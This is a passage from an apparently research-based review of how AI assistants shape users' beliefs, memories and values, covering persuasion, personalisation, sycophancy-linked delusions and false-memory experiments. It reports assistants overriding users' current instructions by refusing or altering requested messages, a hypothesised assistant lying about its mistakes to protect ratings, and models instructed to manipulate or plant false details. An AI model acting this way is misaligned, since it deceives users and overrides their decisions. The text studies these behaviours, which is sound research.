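- Supplements: the manipulative version reversed more people's preferences than the cards did. The other version was *worse* than the cards at strengthening existing preferences, and neither had a detectable effect on commitments.

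The health results may reflect Gemini's caution on medical topics, which participants found repetitive, or the cards may have been unusually persuasive. Results in India also differed from those in the other two countries on nearly every measure. A developer who tested an assistant only on British voters would therefore learn little about its effect on Indian patients.

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies from the manipulative version contained at least one of the tactics, compared with 8.8% from the other, yet the two versions were about equally effective. Participants moved less towards the model's side when it appealed to fear and guilt, and more when it maligned other groups. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when a participant was already resisting. Still, they are a good reason not to use a count of manipulative phrases to measure how much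 a system changes people, or to use how much it changes people to measure how manipulative its language is.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found something similar on a smaller scale. Its 233 participants talked with an AI agent about hypothetical financial or relationship problems, each of which had one good option and three harmful ones. When the agent had a hidden harmful aim, people switched to a harmful option in 61% of the financial cases and 42% of the relationship cases. With a neutral agent, the figures were 28% and 13%, though the abstract gives the first as 36%. A third agent, which had a hidden aim and a list of established psychological tactics, was no more effective than the agent with only the aim. But it was easier to spot. In the financial cases, 29% of its users mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared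 with 13% for the agent without the list.

Nobody in this study stood to lose anything, so people might be more careful with their own savings. But most participants described even the manipulative agents as helpful, so asking users whether an assistant helped them is a poor way to tell whether it manipulated them.

### Whether it helps to know the person

An AI system can evidently change people's beliefs without a detailed model of the user. Whether such a model makes the system more persuasive is a separate question, and much of the worry about personalised assistants depends on it.

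Early results suggested that messages are more persuasive when they are matched to the reader's psychology. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) reported that, across four studies with 1,788 people, messages that ChatGPT had matched to the reader's psychological profile had more influence than unmatched ones. In another early study, *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, people rated real political advertisements as more persuasive when the advertisements suited their own level of openness to experience, but these ratings did not measure whether they changed their minds.

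The best-known result comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated a topic such as school uniforms for about ten minutes against either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received information on the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2% higher than when the opponent was a person without it.

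Writers often quote that figure as the benefit of personalisation. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), for instance, describes it as the gain over a persuader with no personal data. But the comparison changes two things at once, by replacing a human with GPT-4 and by adding the facts. GPT-4 *without* the facts already had 21.9% higher odds than a human, though this could be chance. To isolate the facts, one has to compare the two GPT-4 conditions:

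1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49

This is an increase of about 49%. The original article reported it as statistically significant, but in September 2026 Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues published an *Author Correction* to fix a calculation error. The plausible range is from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase, so the study doesn't establish that the facts helped.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Giving the model information about the participant increased its persuasive effect by 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, with a plausible range of 0.22 to 0.64. No method of personalisation added more than 1 point.

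Facts mattered much more. Models instructed simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, while those instructed to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Across the different strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points. The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

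For one of these methods, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would shift a person's opinion, given the conversation so far. At every turn, the system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. This made open-weight models 2.3 points more persuasive, and the leading commercial models about 0.6 points. Giving the predicting model the participant's demographics, politics and stated reasons as well again added less than 1 point. So in these conversations, most of the benefit seems to have come from choosing replies that would work on many people.

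### Why the studies seem to disagree

After their correction, Salvi and colleagues report a range that includes an effect as small as the one Hackenburg and colleagues found, so the two results conflict less than before. If both are right, knowing a few facts about someone makes an AI system slightly more persuasive.

Some of the remaining disagreement probably arises because the studies used different information to personalise messages. Matz and colleagues fitted messages to psychological traits, Salvi and colleagues supplied demographic facts, and Hackenburg and colleagues supplied the person's existing opinion and reasons, with demographics in some versions. A person's fear of being left out might be a better guide than their age to which argument for school uniforms will appeal to them.

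The format of the conversation may also affect how much a profile helps. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, GPT-4 could write only a sentence or two at each stage, so it had to choose one line of argument, and a profile could help it choose. In a longer conversation, a model can try several arguments and learn from the participant's responses which ones work, so a profile adds less. No study has tested this explanation, but it would also fit the PUPPET experiment, where five to ten turns of conversation shifted people's beliefs about equally whether or not the model had their questionnaire answers.

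Personalisation can also make an assistant less persuasive. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 British participants to judge an invented flood-defence budget that experts had recommended, then had GPT-5.4 argue against the experts. For some participants, the assistant said it would use their background, then framed its explanations around their job or hobbies. When its tone was neutral, this tailored assistant lowered confidence in the experts by about 7 points less than the plain one did. A warm tone removed that disadvantage, but the warm, tailored assistant was still no more persuasive than the plain one. Whichever assistant they talked to, between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it afterwards.

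The arguments stayed the same in all four conditions, so this experiment tested the effect of personalising how they were presented. An analogy to gardening gives a gardener no new information about floods. Announcing the personalisation may also make people suspicious, so a competent manipulator wouldn't tell Alice that it was about to use what it knew about her father.

An assistant working from outdated or mistaken notes about its users could persuade them less well than one with no notes. In both studies in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), donation appeals written for the wrong sort of person raised less than generic ones. Correctly personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in only one of the studies.

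Yazan and colleagues point to another way that researchers can overestimate the effect of personalisation. In work by Lin and colleagues on political persuasion, an analysis of three experiments identified personalisation as the most effective strategy, but every participant had received personalised answers. When a fourth experiment added a group that hadn't, there was no significant difference between the groups.

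### What a short conversation cannot show

Most of these experiments gave a model a few facts about a person and a few minutes of conversation. An assistant that has talked with Alice for a year knows which of her worries recur, which arguments she has already rejected, and which suggestions she followed. It can wait for a good moment to raise a subject. It also has her trust, which was associated with larger shifts in belief in Costello and colleagues' data. A null result for six demographic facts is therefore weak evidence about how such an assistant would affect her beliefs. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that had explicitly built in personalisation, and reports that most studies used a single, simplified encounter.

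The closest trial so far is reported in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind. For five days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day getting relationship advice from a chatbot. One group's chatbot had access to the previous days' conversations. A second group's chatbot had a profile of the user, drawn from a survey of their psychology, life events and habits that took a median of 26 minutes to fill in. A third group's chatbot had no information about the user.

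People in all three groups came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful, and felt closer to it. Neither kind of personalisation detectably affected these changes. On the first day, people with either personalised chatbot were less inclined to take its advice. The memory chatbot had no memories yet, so they can't explain its result. The researchers suggest that its instructions about how to personalise may have been responsible.

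They also tested whether people would defer to the chatbot when it suggested impossible uses for a household object, and personalisation again made no difference. People with the memory chatbot accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions, but this was one of many exploratory comparisons and may be due to chance.

This is useful evidence that a rich profile doesn't automatically make an assistant more influential. It doesn't show whether an assistant could use a profile to steer users, because the chatbot had no hidden aim and wasn't trying to change anyone's mind. A better test would give a harmless persuasive goal to assistants with months of real history and compare them with assistants with the same goal but no history.

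### How long the effects last

Hackenburg and colleagues went back a month later to some of the participants who had talked to GPT-4o about a political issue. Between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained, which is a lot for a conversation of about nine minutes.

It also makes small effects harder to dismiss. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that Alice's assistant returns to the same subject every day, that personalisation adds 0.43 points each time, and that 40% of any effect survives a month. If the effect fades at a steady rate, about 97% of it survives each day, and the daily additions build up towards

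0.43 / (1 − 0.97) ≈ 14 points

This sum can't be taken as a forecast. The same calculation for the 8.3 points that a conversation produces without personalisation gives well over 200 points on a 100-point scale, so the effects can't simply keep adding up. The tenth conversation about the same issue presumably changes beliefs much less than the first, but nobody has measured how much less. A small effect in one session could therefore lead to either a small or a substantial effect over a year.

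How long persuasion lasts is especially uncertain for harmful false beliefs. Researchers can follow people for months after persuading them of a reasonable view on tax policy, but if they persuade people of a conspiracy theory, they have to correct it the same day and can't observe how long the belief would have lasted.

### Users who developed delusions

The evidence for extreme changes of belief over long periods consists of records of real conversations. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reports that the Human Line Project, a support organisation, had documented almost 300 cases in which long exchanges with chatbots left people highly confident of outlandish beliefs. Journalists and lawyers have linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths.

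For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues obtained the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from a chatbot. The logs contained 391,562 messages. Where the chatbot's model was known, it was mostly GPT-4o. The researchers defined 28 kinds of behaviour and had a language model label every message for them. The model's labels agreed only moderately well with the researchers' own.

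Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Some believed they had discovered faster-than-light travel, and all 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point. The chatbot attributed great significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5% of its messages, and implied that it had feelings or was conscious in 21.2%. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest within the next three messages. Conversations also lasted more than twice as long after romantic messages as after others.

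It is natural to read these logs as a chatbot talking people into delusions, but other explanations fit them too:

- The delusion may have come first. Someone who already believes they have made a great discovery will ask a chatbot about it, and a sycophantic chatbot will agree.
- Each may have fed the other, so that neither started it.
- Something else, such as isolation or lack of sleep, may have produced both the long conversations and the beliefs.

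The logs can't separate these, because everyone in the sample reported harm. There are no matching logs from people who heard the same flattery and stayed well, so nobody can compare how often flattery precedes a delusion with how often it doesn't. The researchers also had no diagnoses, and the logs may omit earlier conversations. Some people develop delusions every year without using a chatbot, and over a billion people use these systems, so several hundred cases of delusions among users would not be surprising even if chatbots had no effect. Moore and colleagues describe their results as correlations.

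The chatbot's side of the exchange is easier to test. *DelusionEval* (2026) took 677 conversation histories from 18 people who had reported such spirals and had newer models write the next replies. The models still showed behaviours associated with the spirals. Because every model gets the same history, differences between their replies must come from the models. But no user reads these replies, so the test can't show how they would affect anyone's beliefs.

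*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* uses a formal model to study causation. An ideal Bayesian revises their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, so the paper's result is that a user can spiral without reasoning badly. As a simpler example than the paper's, suppose a user gives an idea even odds, and the chatbot offers ten pieces of supporting evidence, each 1.5 times as likely if the idea is true as if it is false. The odds rise to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, a probability of 98%. If the chatbot picked those ten from a pool with just as much evidence against the idea, and the user didn't allow for this, the conclusion is unfounded even though each step was reasonable.

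Such a model shows that sycophancy *could* cause delusions, and Costello and colleagues' experiments show that a chatbot can raise belief in false theories within minutes. Together with the logs, they make it plausible that chatbots have worsened some people's delusions. Finding out how often this happens would require comparing similar users of more and less sycophantic models and tracking their mental health over time. The companies that run the chatbots are best placed to do this because they have the conversations of the users who stayed well.

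## Effects on what users remember

Alice can look up a chatbot's claim that salt is harmless, but if it tells her that her doctor seemed unconcerned about her blood pressure last spring, she may have only her own memory of the appointment to check this against. In MIT Media Lab's *AI doesn't just lie it can make you believe it*, the researcher Pat Pataranutaporn contrasts this kind of influence with deepfakes. He argues that someone who can convince people they once read something on a real newspaper's website doesn't need to build a fake one. "People don't usually question their own memory," he says.

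### Why a memory can change afterwards

People remember an event partly by reconstructing it from incomplete traces and filling the gaps with expectations, general knowledge and things they have heard since. Someone else can therefore change their memory of it just by talking to them.

The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus made this *misinformation effect* famous. *Time in mind* describes the classic experiment, in which people watch a simulated car accident at a stop sign. Some then answer a question that mentions a yield sign, and they often later report confidently that they saw one.

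Psychologists have proposed several explanations. The false detail may overwrite the original memory, or both may survive, with the false one easier to retrieve. People may also remember both signs but mistakenly think they saw the one they only read about. The right cue might bring back the original memory if it survives, but otherwise only an outside record can correct the mistake.

### A chatbot that interviews witnesses

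Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, including Loftus, adapted this kind of experiment for chatbots in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024). Two hundred people watched a silent security video of an armed robbery and then played Pac-Man for a few minutes. A control group had no interview. Everyone else answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which assumed something false. One asked about a security camera at the place where the robbers had dropped off their car, although they had arrived on foot.

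Some participants answered the questions on a form, and others answered them for a chatbot with a fixed script. A third group talked to GPT-4, which also commented on their answers. The researchers had told it to confirm the false details and elaborate on them. When one participant answered yes to the question about the camera, GPT-4 said the answer was correct and added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle.

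The researchers then tested everyone's memory of the video, and did so again a week later. They counted a false memory whenever someone leaned towards "yes" on one of the five false details.

| Interview | False memories out of 5, same day | After a week |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Form | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| GPT-4 with feedback | 1.82 | 1.84 |

In the memory test on the first day, people who had talked to GPT-4 had over three times as many false memories as the control group, and 1.7 times as many as people who had filled in the form. A week later, the GPT-4 group's number had hardly changed but the control group's had nearly doubled, so the gap between the two groups narrowed from an average of 1.28 false memories per person to 0.82. The first test may have caused some of the control group's increase, because it asked even that group about details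 such as a robber's tattoo.

Chan and colleagues also report that GPT-4 roughly doubled people's confidence in their false memories, from 0.48 to 1.02 on a scale from 0 to 3. Any false memory scores at least 1 on that scale, so an average of 0.48 must include zeros where people had no false memory. Some of the difference therefore probably reflects how many people had false memories rather than how sure they were. Confidence in true memories was about the same in every group.

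The experiment didn't include a human interviewer with the same instructions, so it can't show whether a chatbot is worse than one. Earlier research found that confirming feedback increases false memories in witness interviews.

It can also be hard to tell a false memory from deference to the chatbot. One participant wasn't sure that any of the robbers had a tattoo. GPT-4 replied that this didn't match its records and that few people had noticed the tattoo, and the participant later reported having seen it. The participant may have come to remember a tattoo, or may have assumed that a police system knew better. Telling participants that the chatbot's claim was false would help to distinguish the two, because someone who had only deferred could take the answer back, while someone with a false memory might still picture the tattoo.

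### Edited pictures, articles and summaries

Later experiments used other materials and newer models. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Human Memories*, showed 200 people 24 images and, after an unrelated task, a second set. Each group's second set contained either the original images, AI-edited versions, AI-generated videos of the originals, or AI-generated videos of the edited versions. Some edits added soldiers to a scene or removed the visible effects of climate change. Videos of edited images had the largest effect. People who saw them had 2.05 times as many false memories as people who saw the originals again, and 1.19 times as much confidence in them. When the edits had changed people in the image, 45.3% of the memories this group reported were false.

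These weren't the participants' own photos. Someone who was at a party can better check an edited picture against their own memory, although this will help less as the memory fades. Phones can now edit photos as they take them, for example by removing unwanted objects, so people may end up with altered records of their own lives without meaning to falsify anything.

In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot could introduce small falsehoods into a discussion of an article someone had just read. The 180 participants each read an article about Thai elections, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. They then read an honest or misleading AI summary, discussed the article with an honest or misleading GPT-4o, or did neither. Finally, they answered 15 questions about the article's contents, including five about the false details.

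People who had talked to the misleading chatbot reported the most false memories and the fewest true ones. They were also less confident in their true memories than people who had used an honest system (Hedrih, 2026, *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*). Chan and colleagues had found no such drop in confidence. If the drop is real, a misleading assistant could make Alice doubt things she remembers correctly, as well as give her false memories.

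The abstract of the 2025 study reports that misleading summaries also increased false memories, but Hedrih describes that increase as small enough to be due to chance. With only 36 people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

A larger trial by a different team found a strong effect from summaries alone. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (2026), Sim, Eiger and Kohno used road signs, as Loftus had. According to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026), the team showed 331 people an animation of a red car that approaches a stop or yield sign, turns and hits a pedestrian. One or two days later, participants read an accurate or a misleading summary. Those who read the accurate one remembered key details correctly 83.6% of the time, compared with 44.8% for those who read the misleading one. It made no difference whether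 the researchers attributed the summary to an AI system or a person.

The delay may explain why summaries had a clearer effect here than in the 2025 study, which tested people right after they read the article. After a day or two, people remember less of the original to compare with the summary. But the 39-point gap probably overstates the harm to memory, because the accurate summary may have refreshed people's memories.

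Sim, Eiger and Kohno also checked how ChatGPT and Gemini summarize such videos when nobody asks them to mislead. On average, the summaries left out about half of the central events, and 95% didn't mention that the car had hit anyone. The memory experiment tested altered details, so it doesn't show how these omissions would affect a witness's memory.

### Memory errors without deception

People can also misremember where an idea came from after using an honest assistant. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), 184 participants came up with ideas and wrote a sentence about each, sometimes with a chatbot's help. A week later, they were worse at recalling whether an idea or sentence was their own if they had used the chatbot. They did worst when only the idea or only the sentence was theirs, and they tended to overestimate their accuracy. If Alice and her assistant work out a plan together, she may later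 remember it as entirely her own.

In *Tell Me What I Missed* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2026), 28 people watched a 36-second robbery video and wrote a witness statement with GPT's help. One group used the default GPT, and the other used a version that followed a standard protocol for interviewing eyewitnesses. Some people in the default group asked GPT to supply details they might have missed, though it had no access to the video. In that group, people who felt they had understood the event clearly were more likely to trust GPT's output. In the protocol group, people's sense of how clearly they remembered the event matched their performance more closely. The default group also judged the intruder more harshly. The study was small and had no group without AI, so it can't show whether using GPT made anyone's memory worse.

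### Personal details and false childhoods

In the experiments where researchers planted false details, they chose the details in advance, and the system didn't use a model of the person. These experiments therefore show what a system can do when someone sets it up to mislead, but not whether knowing a user well would help it change their memories.

Older research without AI gives some reason to think that systems that model their users would affect what those users remember. In "lost in the mall" studies, researchers try to convince adults that they got lost in a shopping centre as children. A quarter of participants in the original study reported a false memory of this, and 35% did in a larger replication. Chan and colleagues also cite a pooled analysis of eight memory implantation studies, in which about 30% of the 423 participants formed a false memory and another 23% accepted the event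 to some degree. The false memory rate rose to 46% when the suggestion included personal information, the participants had to imagine the event, and there was no photo of it. Since these features occurred together, the figure doesn't show how much the personal information contributed.

Repetition probably also helps false memories form. *Current state of ‘lost in the mall’* describes experiments by Hyman and colleagues, who mixed a false childhood event with real ones supplied by the participants' parents. In one experiment with 51 students, nobody recalled the false event at the first interview, but 17.6% did at the second and 25.4% at the third.

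The researchers had to contact parents to get true stories that would make the false one believable. An assistant with a year of Alice's conversations already has many, and it can return to a subject repeatedly. This makes a personalised false memory plausible, but her memory of last month is likely to be harder to change than her memory of being five.

### Otto's notebook

Alice may also rely on the assistant's records instead of her own memory. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998) discuss a similar case. Inga and Otto both want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he looks up the address in a notebook that he always carries and in which he writes everything important. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's memory because it does for him what Inga's memory does for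 her, and that his mind therefore extends beyond his skull.

If they are right, someone who secretly changed the address in the notebook would be tampering with Otto's memory. An assistant that rewrote its record of Alice's doctor's appointment might be doing the same to her.

Critics have raised several objections:

- Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa argue that a thing can be closely connected to a mental process without being part of it. They add that the marks in a notebook mean something only because people interpret them, whereas thoughts have meaning of their own.
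- Robert Rupert points out that human memory has distinctive features. For example, people remember material better if they produced it themselves, and a notebook has no such tendency.
- Otto may simply believe that the address is in his notebook, and learn the address itself only when he looks.
- If a notebook can be part of a mind, it is hard to say why a phone book or the whole internet can't.

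Clark and Chalmers reply that the third objection adds a needless step, since nobody explains Inga's trip by saying that she first consulted her memory. Later defenders answer Rupert by giving up the claim that the notebook works like a brain. For example, actors at the Globe Theatre could not have kept track of their enormous number of roles without the stage, even though it was nothing like the brain's own memory. Because of the worry about phone books, Clark and Chalmers require that Otto always have the notebook at hand, trust it automatically, and have written down only what he had already accepted.

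An assistant's notes often don't meet these conditions. ChatGPT saves most of its notes without being asked, so Alice may never have accepted them, and the assistant usually reads them, not Alice. Such a file is more like an acquaintance's memory of her than her own memory. The comparison with Otto fits better if she regularly asks the assistant what the doctor told her and acts on the answer. Even then, a made-up entry would not meet the condition that she once accepted it, so on a strict reading the assistant would have destroyed one of her memories without giving her a new one.

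The dispute matters most before Alice looks anything up. People who accept the extended mind think her memory changes when the assistant edits the record, even if she never asks about the appointment, while critics think nothing has happened to her mind yet. Once she reads the false entry, both sides can agree that she is worse off, because it may mislead her in the same way as the summaries in Sim, Eiger and Kohno's experiment. So critics of Clark and Chalmers still have good reason to object to an assistant that rewrites its records.

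### Hallucinating with an AI system

The philosopher Lucy Osler (2025) applies these ideas to chatbots in *Hallucinating with AI*, published in *Philosophy & Technology* in 2026. She treats reliance on a tool as a matter of degree. The more available, trusted and personalised a tool is, the more integrated it becomes into someone's thinking. Otto's notebook is highly integrated, while a metro map that a tourist uses for a few days is much less so.

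Osler borrows a variation from Robert Clowes, in which Otto keeps his favourite places in an app. The company changes its free service, and the app starts showing him the city's ten most popular places instead. Otto doesn't notice and goes where the company sends him. In Osler's own version, Otto asks a chatbot that has access to his past conversations. The chatbot lists a "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art", which doesn't exist, among his favourites, and he searches Manhattan for it. Osler argues that because the chatbot is part of the process by which Otto remembers, and that process has gone wrong, Otto hallucinates *with* it rather than just being told something false.

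Being told about a museum might give Otto only a false belief, but Osler suggests that a generated photo of him there could lead him to remember visiting it. The evidence on photos is mixed. Edited images produced false memories in the 2024 experiment, and in an earlier study half the participants formed at least a partial false memory after seeing a fake childhood photo and doing imagination exercises. But in the pooled analysis, suggestions without a photo produced the highest rate of false memories.

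Osler is more interested in errors that start with the user. In 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail told Sarai, his Replika chatbot companion, that he was an assassin and planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Sarai replied that it was impressed and that the plan was wise. On Christmas Day, Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Doctors later judged that he had psychosis. A diary could have stored Chail's plans but not approved of them. Osler argues that a chatbot does both, which can make a private delusion feel like a shared reality.

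The same could happen with ordinary memories. Couples often remember events together, adding details and correcting each other, though they may become surer of a mistake they share. A chatbot wasn't there, so it usually has to start from the user's account. Someone who describes a break-up selectively can get back a more polished story in which they were the one who suffered, and then treat the chatbot's agreement as confirmation.

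Osler's argument is philosophical, and cases like Chail's can't show how often this happens or whether it would have happened without the chatbot. Osler acknowledges that it is speculative to suggest Sarai helped turn Chail's delusion into action. Osler also notes that the practical worry doesn't depend on the theory of extended minds, because chatbots' errors and agreement can still affect how people understand their own lives.

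### When a system would gain from changing a memory

Whether training would lead a system to alter a user's memories depends on how those memories affect the system's score. The following cases are inferred from incentives rather than drawn from research findings.

An assistant could get better ratings by making its user less likely to remember its mistakes. Suppose Alice rates her assistant at the end of each month. She has a 60% chance of remembering a serious mistake, and would take off 2 points out of 10 if she did. If the assistant can reduce that chance to 30% by describing the episode misleadingly, its expected rating rises by 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 points. If she would take off 8 points for catching it in a lie, lying improves its expected rating only if the chance of being caught is below 0.6/8, or 7.5%. Never mentioning the mistake again is much safer for the assistant and may work nearly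 as well. A system that is rewarded only for its next reply would have less reason to do either.

Some objectives would reward the opposite. If the assistant's score depended on Alice getting her medication right, it could gain by reminding her that it once gave her the wrong dose, so that she would check.

**Earlier commitments.** An assistant that scores outcomes by Alice's satisfaction at each moment could gain if she came to remember her instruction about fast food as a vague wish to eat better. One that scores them by her original wishes could gain if she remembered it as a solemn promise. Neither objective rewards accurate memory for its own sake. An assistant's influence on memory is also a problem for Lang's proposal that it ask a user what she was thinking when she made a decision, since her answer may depend on what the assistant has told her about that decision.

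**A flattering life story.** If Alice enjoys hearing that she was right in every family argument, training an assistant on her approval rewards it for agreeing and for repeating her version later. Live Science's *AI hallucinations work both ways, study shows* reports Osler's view that making chatbots less sycophantic would reduce profits, because most of them make money from engagement. But the most flattering story isn't always the most profitable. An assistant rewarded for Alice's return visits might get more reward from telling her that her friends always let her down and only the assistant listened.

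A system could also gain by preserving a memory that would otherwise fade. If Alice talks to it for longer when she is angry with her sister, it could keep quoting her account of their quarrel back to her. Even if every quotation were accurate, she might take longer to forgive her sister.

Some evidence bears on these incentives indirectly. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the assistant lied to simulated users about failed bookings, but the users had never seen the bookings fail, so they had no accurate memory for the assistant to change. The studies of sycophancy make it plausible that an assistant would endorse a user's self-serving story, but they do not show that it would do so to change what the user remembers.

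A more direct test could extend that experiment by giving simulated users memories that fade and can be altered by suggestion. These users would rate the assistant based on what they remember of earlier conversations. Researchers could train a second assistant the same way, but with users whose memories never change, and check both assistants' descriptions of past conversations against the logs. If only the first assistant learned to misdescribe the past, it would have learned to exploit its users' unreliable memories.

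## Effects on users' goals, values and conduct

Researchers can check a memory against a video of the event, but they have no such record of what Alice valued last year. They have to ask her, and her answer may depend on what she has just been thinking about. Her goals would also have changed somewhat without an assistant, so a study needs a comparison group. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), which measured a feeling rather than a goal, found that people who talked to a chatbot every day became gradually less lonely over a week, but so did the control group.

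A study also has to last long enough. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice on three real dilemmas, each a conflict between someone's ambitions and their ties to other people. After each dilemma, participants completed a standard values questionnaire. Before advising on the second one, most of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help them think without recommending anything. The others read a fixed AI-written list of considerations.

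After their conversations, people gave more weight to personal values, mainly those concerned with their own success. Their answers shifted 0.31 to 0.43 points more than the readers' did, on a scale from 1 to 6. The difference had almost vanished after the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI system. A questionnaire given right after a chat can therefore detect a change that is mostly gone by the next task, whereas a person's overall ranking of values usually shifts over years. The conversations took about four minutes longer than the reading, so extra time to think may explain part of the effect.

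### Conversations that could distort a person's judgement

The largest study of real use is by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*. They analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, during a week in December 2025. Another Claude model rated each relevant conversation for its potential to distort three things:

- Beliefs, as when Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information.
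- Value judgements, as when a user leaves it to Claude to decide who is in the wrong.
- Actions, as when a user lets Claude make decisions that depend on the user's own values.

The ratings used a four-level scale from none to severe. Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and the other two kinds were rarer. Rates were much higher on personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software. The model's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a fairly loose test with only four levels.

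Users usually asked for this kind of help. In one group of conversations, they went back to Claude dozens of times for romantic messages. Claude supplied the exact wording, the emojis and the number of hours to wait before replying, and users appeared to send the messages as written. In another group of about 50 conversations, users had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on, and many regretted it. Some said "it wasn't me" or that they should have listened to their own intuition.

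Most of the ratings describe how a conversation could affect someone, not necessarily how it did. If Alice asks for help with a break-up message, she may already have made up her mind and want only better wording. She could then send Claude's draft word for word and mean all of it. The transcript would look much the same if Claude had talked her into the break-up.

Sharma and colleagues therefore looked separately for signs of actual distortion, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but none of distorted value judgements. These figures probably miss many cases, because someone who regrets sending a message has little reason to tell Claude, and people who had adopted a false belief mostly still held it, so they had no reason to complain. But some of them may have come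 to believe the same thing anyway, and the study had no comparison group to show how many.

### Why the rates rose, and what users liked

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025.

Anthropic had released new models shortly before, but the rise continued over several months, so the release can't fully explain it. People may have come to trust Claude more and told it more about their troubles. The subjects they discussed also changed, although the rate rose within the riskiest subjects too.

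The mix of people giving ratings may also have changed. Suppose that out of 1,000 ratings, 600 are about plain errors and 20 (2%) are about worrying conversations. If a better model cuts the ratings about errors to 200, the total falls to 600, and the same 20 ratings make up 3.3% of it.

Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to conversations in general. Approval was also above average when there were signs that a user had adopted a false belief, but well below average when there were signs of distorted actions, presumably because those signs often included regret.

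Training directly on these ratings would therefore reward some of this behaviour, but developers don't have to do that. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to pick the best. The replies it picked took over the user's judgement about as often as the average reply did, so the reward model did little to encourage or prevent the behaviour.

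### An assistant that holds a user to an earlier decision

The people in these conversations seem to have got the agreement or scripts they asked for. But an assistant can also resist a request because it doesn't fit its picture of the user. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, calls it *relational schema lock-in* when an assistant lets its accumulated understanding of a user override the user's current instruction without their permission.

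Yang collected 118 public reports of assistants that drew on past exchanges or interfered with what a user wanted. In one, a user asked for another image prompt and said it was a final attempt. The assistant listed the user's earlier "final" attempts that day, described them as procrastination and refused to help. Yang chose the reports for their relevance, so they can't show how common such behavior is.

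In the second study, six models each held ten-round conversations with a simulated executive who had removed a senior employee. In three versions, the executive defended the decision, wavered over it or came to regret it. The executive then reversed course without giving a reason and asked for either an email offering the employee the job back or an announcement ruling out a return. Yang ran each version 15 times per model, for 270 requests in total.

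In a second scenario, a founder spent ten rounds planning to take a company public, then decided to keep it private and asked for an email telling the board about the decision.

| Model | Wrote the message about Alex | Of those, made unrequested changes | Told the board the company would stay private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 45 | 3 | 0 of 15 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 of 45 | 9 | 0 of 15 |
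| GLM-5 | 34 of 45 | 13 | 7 of 15 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 of 45 | 29 | 1 of 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44 of 45 | 8 | 1 of 15 |
| GPT-5.5 (GPT-5.4 for the board email) | 45 of 45 | 9 | 0 of 15 |

Five of the models also received the requests about Alex in a fresh conversation and wrote all 130 messages, so the resistance came from the conversation history rather than a general reluctance to write such messages. Most of the unrequested changes only softened the wording, for example by adding an apology. The results were worse for the board emails. In 36 of the 90 runs, the model's email announced a pause or delay instead of the founder's decision, and in another 45 the model wrote no email.

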